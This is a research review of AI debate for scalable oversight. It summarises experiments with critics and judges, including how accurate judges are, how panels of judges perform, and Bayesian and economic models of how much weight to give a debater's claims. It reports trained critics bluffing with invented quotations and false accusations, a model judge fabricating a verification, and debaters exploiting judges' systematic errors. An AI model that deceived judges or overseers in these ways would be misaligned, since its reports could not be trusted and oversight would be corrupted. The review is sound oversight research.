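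Researchers disagree about whether these false claims are a fault. The Google DeepMind team argues that a lying critic can be part of a debate that works correctly. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the critique, the rebuttal and the critic, so only that first answer has to be correct and honest. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case available whether or not the client is guilty. The proposer has to write solutions that survive such an attack, and the attack should usually be more effective when a solution has real flaws.

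Some results support them. With the weakened judge, proposers did about as well against a critic told to mislead as against an ordinary one. In the other team's experiment, the proposer's accuracy kept rising even as the judge rejected more of its correct answers.

An example shows how that last result is possible. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but only 30% and 10% after the critic learns to bluff. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but the proposer earns three times as much reward for a correct solution as for a wrong one, so training still pushes it towards correct ones. This holds as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, even if its overall accuracy falls.

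The other team regards the false critiques as a failure of the protocol. Its members accept that a developer who cares only about the proposals might tolerate them, but point out that the critic is always rewarded for a rejection, is never rewarded for honesty and speaks last. They expect other models to behave the same way in the same game.

There are at least four reasons to take their side seriously:

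- **The signal can disappear.** If the critic's bluffs always work, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward, and the proposer learns nothing. The collapse in the runs without word limits shows that this is a practical danger.
- **The critic may stop looking for real flaws.** Kenton and colleagues admit that theirs did not live up to the attorney ideal. It pointed out some specific mistakes, but it also wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".
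- **Some developers want to keep the critic.** Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for instance, would let a second debater block outputs during deployment. Kenton and colleagues themselves suggest that developers could sometimes run the whole debate after training to catch bad behaviour. A critic that has learned to accuse every solution would be a poor alarm.
- **The critic and the proposer are one model.** Training that rewards fabricated quotations in one role changes the same weights that produce answers in the other. The team's main reason for using debate is that bad habits rewarded in training may spread to other behaviour, and it leaves the effect of debate on deception to future work. Separate models would avoid the overlap but double the memory needed.

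The DeepMind argument is therefore sound for its intended use, where correct answers keep their advantage and nobody relies on the critic after training. It doesn't help a judge decide whether to believe a particular critique, and a critic trained this way makes that decision harder because it accuses almost everyone.

### Proposed remedies

The other team suggests penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Neither training experiment penalized false claims of flaws. But if the same weak judge decides which critiques are spurious, the proposer gains a reason to call every critique spurious, including the accurate ones. The penalty would work best for claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the solution.

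Their second suggestion is for both debaters to write their final statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer agree at first and attack only once the proposer can't reply. However, the critic couldn't answer the proposer's last statement either. Giving only the proposer a final turn has worked better so far, except on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues propose trying other protocols and adding rules to the judge's instructions. Adding rules may not help, because they had already told the judge to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the critic was instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions, yet the weakened judge still accepted invented quotations. A rule that requires a specific action, such as finding each quoted phrase before counting it as evidence, might work better than a general warning.

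A designer could also leave the critic untrained so that it never learns to bluff. Arcadia Alignment's results support this, since ordinary critiques helped about as much as the most damaging ones. But when Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics in preliminary runs, the proposer did no better than with no critic, and they concluded that the two must train together. The experiments differ in their tasks and models, and best-of-N applies much less pressure than full training. A proposer trained long enough against an unchanging critic may learn what that critic misses.

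## How often judges reach the right verdict

To find out whether debate works, researchers usually give judges questions with known answers and count the correct verdicts. But a judge can reach the correct verdict without noticing that a debater has falsely claimed to understand something.

Elasky and colleagues describe a trial debate on a mathematics problem in which the proposer's answer was correct but depended on an unproved claim about which sequence of numbers was the extreme case. The critic accepted the claim without verifying it and endorsed the solution. A judge could easily have trusted the critic and reached the right verdict by relying on a check that nobody had made. In another trial debate, about giving candies to 25 students, the critic wrote that "the arithmetic is verified", but the answer was wrong.

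### Results from 2022 to 2024

Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long passages. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), however, reported that judges who could not read the passage were more accurate after debates between people who could read it than after consultancy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate which of two answers to a question about a science-fiction story was right. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. After a debate, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gain that Arnesen and colleagues later got from training debaters was also on reading questions.

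Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on tasks with no hidden text, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate did little better there than letting the judge answer alone. It could make the judge less accurate when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model as the debaters.

### Why a hidden text makes false claims easier to expose

If the judge cannot see the text, a debater can often refute a false claim by quoting the relevant passage. Suppose one debater says that it has read the whole story and that nobody explains why the captain left. The opponent can quote the sentence that explains it. Some of these experiments also marked quotations as verified, so the judge could trust that they were real and only had to understand one sentence.

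In mathematics or coding, the difficulty usually lies in the reasoning. The judge already has the problem and the proposed solution, so the debaters have no hidden text to reveal. If a critic says that it has followed a proof and that step four does not follow from step three, quoting both steps does not show whether the critic is right. The judge still has to work out whether the inference is valid, and may be unable to.

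Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests some of the gain came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. The 76% and 88% figures are therefore poor guides to how judges would handle a dispute about a proof.

These experiments also leave out cross-examination, the OpenAI team's main remedy for evasive debaters. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that recent human experiments, such as the 2023 study, have not used it, and calls for research on whether it helps.

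### People as judges

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technical subjects in which they were not experts, such as mirror life, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one case.

Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The team balanced the groups so that roughly half of the people in each started with the correct belief. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, once before the debate and once after it, which let the team separate the effect of the debate from what people already knew. In the aircraft example, the choices were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that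 it funded research into them and gave up.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58 before, 68 after | 57 before, 73 after |

The best evidence for debate is how people changed their answers. Of the 38 who began with the right answer, only four ended with the wrong one, whereas about half would have if they had ignored the debate and guessed again. After consultancy, slightly more people moved away from the right answer than towards it, yet confidence rose the most.

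The final accuracy is less impressive, at 53 correct answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing in a sample this small. Participants who started with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, so most of them were still wrong. In a variant, the team asked people after the debate about a different statement on the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, a difference that chance could explain.

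Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. The team pooled the judgments from this experiment and from another in which people went on to discuss the debate. Overall, 61.3% of the judgments were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 27.6% of the judgments and barely improved accuracy, to 75.0%. A developer could act only on confident verdicts, but about one in four would still be wrong. Training debaters against such a filter would also reward them for making judges feel sure.

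### Models as judges

When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy.

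The team also instructed some models to hold a correct or an incorrect general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then responded to debate and consultancy in opposite ways:

| Belief given to the judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.4%, then 93.4% | 92.0%, then 75.0% |
| Incorrect | 13.1%, then 8.1% | 11.0%, then 21.0% |

With only one side to read, this judge tended to adopt whatever view the consultant was arguing, which was false half the time. With both sides to read, it could find support for what it already believed. Neither effect is visible in the average for debate, which fell from 52% to 51%. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60% on average, and improved with either belief. The instructions told judges to keep to their assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some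 of these results may reflect how a model handles this conflict.

### Wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection

In a proposer–critic debate, the judge is more likely to accept a bad answer if the critic falsely says it has checked the solution, or concedes a point it has not followed. The judge is more likely to reject a good answer if the critic falsely claims to have found a flaw.

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. Suppose 70 out of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts 15 of the wrong answers and a judge who rejects 15 of the correct ones are both 85% accurate if they make no other errors. Only the second judge could have been misled by false accusations.

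The two errors also affect training differently. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The percentages in the table are the errors they report divided by the number of wrong or correct answers the proposer gave, so they are approximate.

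| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Wrong answers accepted after consultancy / debate | Correct answers rejected after consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 49% / 22% | 1% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 70% / 47% | 4% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 61% / 33% | 5% / 5% |
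| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 42% / 42% | 7% / 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | 38% / 43% | 16% / 12% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, almost entirely because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. They still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers. Judges rarely rejected correct answers, because these critics could agree with the proposer and seldom objected when the answer was correct. Wrongful rejection became the main concern when researchers trained critics to win, as in the experiments that Kenton and colleagues (2026) discuss.

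Mistakes in the answer key can distort the count of judges' errors. In an earlier experiment by the same team, on a programming benchmark called BigCodeBench, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The team traced this to faulty problems and tests. One problem required a series covering every day from a start date to an end date, inclusive. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's acceptance of them was counted as an error.

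### What a judge needs before debate helps

Elasky and colleagues mainly report macro-F1. For correct answers, they calculate precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They do the same for wrong answers and average the two F1 scores. A judge who accepted every answer in the Opus puzzle debates would be 60.8% accurate but have an F1 of 0.76 on correct answers and zero on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.38.

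The scores show why the critic has to be better than the judge at classifying answers. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critique was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had no greater ability to rely on.

The judges that benefited from debate were able to test a specific objection, but they did not need to be able to solve the problems themselves. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the puzzles alone, yet debate more than halved its wrongful acceptances, while the gpt-oss judge could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing from debate. In one debate, the task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge worked through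 the examples in the problem and accepted the program. The critic then argued that n nodes always give a total of at least 2n − 1, while the program rejected only totals below n. The judge tried a three-node tree, which neither debater had done, and found that its total was 5, although the program had treated a smaller total as possible. It then rejected the program.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, add mathematics problems and describe the requirement as a capability threshold that varies by subject. The gpt-oss judge was below it for code but did better with debate than with consultancy in mathematics. However, the result depends on the comparison:

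| Mathematics judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges were less accurate when the proposer argued for its answer than when they saw the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate did no more than restore the lost accuracy. Only Qwen3.5-35B was more accurate with a full debate than with the answer alone. A designer should therefore compare debate with showing the judge the answer alone, as well as with consultancy.

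Upgrading the judge reduces the benefit of debate. When the 122-billion-parameter model that was also debating replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, the judge's score on code rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after debate. The stronger judge could find most of the errors without a critic. Simplifying the original judge's prompt was enough to halve debate's advantage, because the longer prompt had made that judge overrule correct answers too often.

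A commenter with experience of earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 can favour judges who reject more often. The team replied with plain accuracy figures, which also favoured debate, by about 11 percentage points in both puzzle pairings and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models on code. The commenter also said that the format was not adversarial, which the team accepted, and that it sounded like "a scaffolded grader". Since nobody told the critic to mislead the judge or rewarded it for misleading, the results show how judges cope with honest mistakes and careless endorsements but provide little evidence about how they cope with deliberate lies.

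### Right verdicts without checking

Judges often reached the right verdict without checking anything themselves. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a sample of judges' explanations and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code or trying a new input. The gpt-oss judge had done such work in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67% and 53%. The judges in the three successful pairings had done such work in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after debate. No person verified Claude Opus's labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact rates.

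A judge that relies on the critic will be right whenever the critic is right. In the June update, Elasky and colleagues found that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Recall also fell for the other judges, from 0.90 to 0.56 in the case of gpt-oss. The team concludes that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, although their prompt told them to verify the solution. The drop overstates how much the judges relied on the critic, because the questions that critics get wrong are also likely to be harder. Judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots.

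A model judge can also falsely claim to have checked an argument. In one debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table stating that the program handled zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The program contained no such case. In another debate, both debaters agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it over a supposed bug that the line directly above it made impossible.

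### Panels of judges

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 65% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, the vote is right 35% of the time. If all three believe the same false claim, their vote is no better than one judge's verdict.

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and combined their answers afterwards. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the second figure to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups.

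When people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes after reading it, their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose only slightly, from 54.3% to 57.1%.

Discussion could make language-model judges less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The decline came from panels in which most judges started out correct, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Without the consensus rule, judges in the minority still tended to give in, and those defending the right answer did so more often than those defending the wrong one (25.8% versus 17.7%).

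The accuracy of mixed panels of seven judges rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. These panels combined different models, but the team had also given the judges different personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve any of the methods. For now, the evidence favours using different models as judges and collecting each judge's vote before any discussion.

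### Errors that a debater can aim for

Average accuracy can also mislead because trained debaters do not raise points at random. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting any systematic errors judges make. They suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk, but expect larger juries to help little if the members share a bias. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their experiment measures average performance, not how judges would cope with debaters free to search for the judges' weaknesses.

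The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of ordinary questions, when nobody knows which ones. Even if ε is only 1%, the judge could be wrong about nearly every dispute if debaters learn to steer them all towards those questions.

The post proposes requiring arguments to withstand such errors. Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a rule that marks the judge's answers to at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable, and he may replace those answers with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. A copy of Bob saved at the start decides which answers to reject, so that he can't change his rule during the debate.

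One reader pointed out that the questions that matter to any one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could reject the answers to all of them and defeat a true statement. Another asked how anyone could measure ε on questions whose answers nobody knows. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers might have to raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it slightly, which would set ε by what keeps the system useful rather than by what is safe.

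An experiment with images suggests that debate may at least slow this kind of exploitation. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a follow-up to the 2018 digit experiment, researchers varied how hard the debaters tried to win. When the judge did not learn, accuracy fell under consultancy as the agents became more capable but stayed level under debate. However, debate barely outperformed combining the judge's own verdicts on random parts of the image. When the researchers also trained the judges, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

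## How much weight a claim of understanding deserves

A judge who cannot check a debater's claim can still ask how often this debater would make it if it were true, and how often the debater would make it if it were false. If the two rates are equal, the claim carries no information, however confident it sounds. The further apart they are, the more the claim should change the judge's mind.

### A procedure for the judge

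Bayes' rule turns the two rates into a probability. Let H be the statement the judge wants to settle, such as "this solution is wrong", and let C be the debater's claim, such as "I found a flaw". Then

P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) / [P(C | H) × P(H) + P(C | not H) × P(not H)]

Here P(H) is the probability the judge gave H before hearing the claim, and P(H | C) is the probability afterwards. P(C | H) is how often the debater makes the claim when H is true, and P(C | not H) is how often it does so when H is false. The judge can apply the rule in four steps:

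1. **Choose the statement.** "The solution is wrong" and "the critic has found a flaw" can have very different probabilities. In the experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the judge rules only on whether the final answer is correct, so a real gap in the reasoning may not matter.
2. **Estimate its probability before the claim.** Past debates on similar questions with known answers are the best guide.
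3. **Estimate the two rates.** They should come from this debater, in this role and at this stage of training. The critics in that experiment often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, so early figures would have misled a later judge.
4. **Count each piece of evidence once.** A critic that repeats an accusation three times has added nothing after the first. If the judge then checks the supposed flaw, the result of the check replaces the claim.

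### Illustration 1: two critics that report flaws

Suppose that 40 out of 100 proposals are wrong. A selective critic reports flaws in 90% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the right ones. An indiscriminate critic reports flaws in 100% of the wrong proposals and 95% of the right ones.

| | Selective critic | Critic that accuses almost everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported in 40 wrong proposals | 36 | 40 |
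| Flaws reported in 60 right proposals | 6 | 57 |
| Chance of a wrong proposal after "I found a flaw" | 36 in 42, or 86% | 40 in 97, or 41% |
| Chance of a wrong proposal after a concession | 4 in 58, or 7% | 0 in 3 |

Both critics use the same words, but the second critic's accusation barely changes the judge's original estimate of 40%. Its claim to have found an error deserves even less belief. If it locates the error in 60% of wrong proposals and bluffs about the rest, only 24 of its 97 accusations (25%) are based on an error it has found.

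By contrast, this critic's rare concession is decisive, because it never concedes when a proposal is wrong. But the judge needs a long record to be sure of that. A critic that has made no concessions on 40 wrong proposals could still have a true concession rate of 7% for wrong proposals. That would be higher than its 5% rate for right ones, so a concession would be slight evidence that the proposal is wrong.

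### Illustration 2: a critic that finds nothing

Suppose an argument has a 30% chance of containing an error, and a critic searches it and reports honestly that it found none. If the critic's find rate is 90%, the chance of an error falls to

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4%.

If the find rate is 1%, the chance falls only to 29.8%. A proposer who writes "my opponent has read the whole proof and found no error" may be telling the truth in either case, but the statement is useful evidence only in the first. For an obfuscated argument, the find rate is close to zero by design.

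The find rate has to be high before a failed search is very reassuring. For a failed search to lower the chance of an error from 30% to 5%, the critic needs a find rate of about 88%. Three critics that each find half of all errors would do nearly as well if they missed errors independently. If they are copies of one model and all miss the same errors, three failed searches leave the chance of an error at 18%, the same as one would. A designer has to measure the find rate on arguments with known errors, because the judge can't take it from the critic's own description of how carefully it read.

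### Illustration 3: a flaw that the critic cannot locate

Now suppose an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. The critic knows where the flaw is in 60% of flawed arguments, and it shows the judge every flaw it knows of. In all other cases, including when the argument is sound, it says "There is a flaw somewhere."

Out of 100 such arguments, 50 are flawed, and the critic shows the flaw in 30 of them. It makes the vague accusation against the other 20 and against all 50 sound arguments. When the judge hears that accusation, the argument is therefore sound in 50 cases out of 70, or 71%. The accusation makes the argument more credible, because the critic would probably have shown a real flaw if there were one.

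This depends on how readily the critic makes the accusation. A more careful critic might make the vague accusation about only five of the 50 sound arguments, because it accuses only when it has separate evidence that the conclusion is false. The argument would then be sound in five of 25 cases, or 20%. This critic makes the accusation about 40% of flawed arguments, so an accusation should make the judge less confident in the argument if the critic makes it about fewer than 40% of sound arguments, and more confident if it makes it about more than 40%.

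The find rate matters here too. If the critic could find only 1% of flaws, the judge would learn almost nothing from the critic's failure to name one, and the argument would still be about 50% likely to be sound.

### Silence from a party that may know nothing

Economists have studied the same inference in markets, where the party with something to hide is often a company manager. They begin with a result called unravelling, which Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* using students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their averages, people will assume that a silent student has about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing theirs. Once they do, the estimate for silent students falls to 2.45, and the process continues until everybody discloses. The argument assumes that disclosure is free,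 nobody can fake a grade, and every student is known to have one.

In practice, managers often keep quiet. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why they withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In the model that Smith presents, a manager has no information with probability p and cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can then hide among those with no news. The model has exactly one equilibrium, in which informed managers disclose values above a threshold T and withhold those below it. The threshold satisfies

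p(μ − T) = (1 − p) ∫ F(t) dt,

where μ is the average value, F(t) is the share of values below t, and the integral runs from the lowest possible value up to T. The threshold is always below the average, and it rises with p. In the example of the students, if a fifth of them have not yet received a grade, those below about 2.62 stay silent. If half have not, those below about 2.83 do.

A flaw that the critic locates is like a disclosed grade because the judge can check it, whereas any critic can say "there is a flaw somewhere", so saying it is like staying silent. If the critic in Illustration 3 always knew where flaws were, its failure to show one would prove the argument sound, as in unravelling. Because it doesn't know where the flaw is in 40% of flawed arguments, its failure to show one makes the argument only 71% likely to be sound.

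The model also explains when feigning misunderstanding helps a debater. Suppose an honest answer to a question would hurt half of the debaters who understand it, and they all say "I don't understand the question," as does everyone who is really confused. If 10% of debaters are really confused, 45 of every 55 such statements are false. If 60% are, only 20 of every 80 are false, and a judge has much less reason to count the statement against the debater.

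Dye's model assumes a manager who cares only about the share price. Smith points out that real managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. Likewise, a language model trained to be honest may admit things that hurt its case. A judge should therefore rely on measurements of a debater's past behaviour where possible, and reason from its incentives only when there are none.

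### Who bears the burden of proof

Both sides in a debate may withhold information. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studied an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Each side can submit verifiable evidence but cannot prove how much it knows, so unravelling fails again. As Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) summarise the model in *Debates and Decisions*, each side may receive signals about whether the right amount lies above or below certain figures, and can withhold these signals but not falsify them. Shin proves that in some equilibria the arbitrator can follow a simple rule, and shows how this rule should change as the two sides become better or worse informed. In the equilibrium Glazer and Rubinstein describe, each side reports only the signals that help it.

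A simpler case shows why the quality of each side's information matters. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the proposer has a 90% chance of having a proof, and if it is false, the critic has a 20% chance of having a refutation. Each side would show any evidence it had, but neither shows any. The claim then has only an 11% chance of being true, because the missing proof is more surprising than the missing refutation. If the 90% and 20% are swapped, the claim has an 89% chance of being true. The burden of proof should fall on the side that would be more likely to have evidence if it were right.

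Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compared this kind of contest with an arbitrator who investigates alone. The contest gave better results even when the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the two parties, because the arbitrator could allocate the burden of proof effectively. This is encouraging for debate, but a judge of AI systems may not know which side was more likely to have evidence, especially when both are copies of one model with different prompts. A fixed rule such as "an argument stands until the critic shows a flaw" places the burden on the critic even when the argument is too long for any critic to search.

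### What a weak reply reveals

A judge can also learn something from a debater's choice of which point to answer. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, five independent facts each favour one of two debaters, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. Both debaters know all five facts. They cannot lie, and they can cite only facts in their own favour. The listener can hear only two arguments.

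There are 32 possible combinations of facts. If a single debater presents both arguments, the best possible rule gives the wrong verdict in four of them. If the debaters speak at the same time, the best rule errs in five. If one speaks and the other replies, it errs in only three. This is the best rule for that last format:

| The first debater cites | The second debater wins only by citing |
|---|---|
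| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

All five facts carry equal weight, but the strength of a reply depends on what it answers. Facts 1 and 3 do not defeat each other. A debater who skips the expected reply has in effect admitted that it was unavailable. If the first debater cites fact 1, the listener should think that debater 20% likely to be right after a reply of fact 2, 75% after fact 3, and 100% after fact 4 or 5.

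People seem to reason this way without being taught to. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students which one city they would cite as an example of improving education, in answer to evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although its location was irrelevant. When the evidence was about Amsterdam, 78% of another group of 62 chose Brussels.

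In an AI debate, a critic might respond to a proof's central lemma by complaining about the notation. A judge could take this as an admission that the critic has no objection to the lemma itself. That inference would be fair if the critic understood the lemma, as the model assumes. But a critic that couldn't follow the lemma might complain about the notation because it had nothing else to say, and the lemma could still be false. The inference is only as strong as the critic's ability to find errors in the lemma.

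Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a format that never produces a wrong verdict. The first debater names three facts as favourable without proving them, and the second wins only by proving that one of them is unfavourable. This is close to a proposer–critic debate, but it works because the second debater always knows which fact to attack. A critic who finds the flaw in only 60% of wrong claims would let the other 40% through.

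### The judging rules of 2019

The OpenAI team behind the physics debates did not ask judges to estimate probabilities. Barnes and colleagues told them to make certain assumptions instead:

- At least one debater is perfectly honest and never lies or misleads. If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has done so, that debater loses.
- If both debaters agree on a claim, it is true.
- If the debate stops early because no challenged objection remains, any objection that a debater conceded would more likely than not have succeeded. There are also no obvious further objections that the judge would probably have accepted.

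These rules let the judge look for a lie instead of weighing two whole arguments. Barnes and colleagues knew that the assumptions might be false, but defended them as a way to create good incentives. If judges who follow the rules prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, a debater's best strategy is to be honest, regardless of how the judges would rule between two liars.

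The team was less sure that the rules suited training, where both debaters may start out dishonest. A judge who rewards only complete honesty gives no credit for lying less. One reader of their post replied that the debater who lied more often would usually be caught first, so training would still push debaters toward honesty.

The rules are a weaker guide to what is true in a particular debate. Suppose that 20% of a proposer's claims are false, and that the critic challenges 60% of the false ones and none of the true ones. About 9% of the claims that both sides agree on will then be false. If an argument rests on ten such claims and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 39%. If the critic challenged 95% of the false claims instead, that chance would be 88%.

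Conceded objections can also mislead. An honest debater may concede an objection that it has a 70% chance of defeating, even though the judge would have accepted that objection only 30% of the time. A debater may also stay silent about a strong objection. If it already has a 90% chance of winning, it should not stake the debate on an objection with an 80% chance of success.

### The circularity

Barnes and colleagues wrote that they were "pretty sure" these instructions did not describe the correct update. The correct update depends on how debaters decide which objections to raise and which to concede, and those decisions depend on how the judge will update.

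The same circularity affects the Bayesian procedure. Suppose that critics say "There is a flaw somewhere" about 80% of flawed arguments and 10% of sound ones. If the judge starts at even odds, hearing the claim raises the probability of a flaw to 89%, so the judge starts rejecting arguments because of it. Training then teaches the critic to make the claim every time, and the probability of a flaw after hearing it drops back to 50%. Once the judge learns to ignore the claim, the critic gains nothing by bluffing. If a word limit or some other penalty discourages empty claims, the critic may go back to making them mainly when they are true, and the claim will again be evidence of a flaw.

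Economic models deal with this by solving for both sides at once. At Dye's threshold, the manager's policy and the investors' inference are each the best response to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein have the listener commit to a rule in advance, then check that the listener would still want to follow the best such rule after hearing the arguments. But these solutions require exact knowledge of what each party might know and want. Barnes and colleagues did not expect their game to have such an equilibrium once they added cross-examination, because a debater's saved copies would have to agree with one another while being unpredictable to the opponent, who is also a copy.

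The safest course for a designer is to choose the judge's rule, train the debaters against it, and then measure their rates again, because the earlier figures describe the debaters as they were before that training.

### Should the judge simply say what is most likely?

A judge who follows Bayes' rule will side with whichever debater seems more likely to be right. Abram Demski argues in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020) that this can be a poor way to train debaters. Early in training, both debaters make many false statements, so catching one of them in a lie is only weak evidence about which answer is correct. Late in training, the first speaker usually picks the best answer and leaves the second to defend a worse one. A judge who knows this will tend to dismiss the second speaker's objections.

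Demski illustrates the late problem with an invented debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, before a judge who can add only two at a time. The first debater says 92. The second says 91 and that the two halves of the list add up to 50 and 41. The first debater could dispute one of the halves, but instead it calls its opponent a liar and relies on the judge's trust in first speakers. If first speakers are right 95% of the time and second speakers always object, Bayes' rule favours the first speaker. A judge who follows it is right in 95% of debates, but never rewards the second speaker for exposing a false answer in the other 5%.

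Other rules have problems too. If every statement stands until the opponent refutes it, the debater with the last word has an advantage. If the first debater to say something visibly false loses, both have a reason to say as little as possible and leave their claims unsupported.

Christiano replied that what a judge infers from silence should depend on how much of the debate remains. If no one challenges a statement and N more steps are available, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it for N steps. If no time remains, the judge should infer nothing from the silence. Christiano also thought that a debater who justified its answer would beat one who did not, which would give the first debater in Demski's example a reason to discuss the halves. He admitted that the judge's assumption fails early in training. Even afterwards, silence implies only that neither debater expected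 to gain much from a challenge. He called what a judge can infer from this "basically the open research question".

Vanessa Kosoy, another respondent, preferred judges to give their honest opinion. She suggested starting from records of human debates, so that the debaters would have more to learn from than wins and losses. She also suggested assigning each debater a side on a yes-or-no question, so that the judge would not know in advance which debater was more likely to be right. Demski agreed that assigned sides would greatly reduce his concern, though they rule out open-ended answers.

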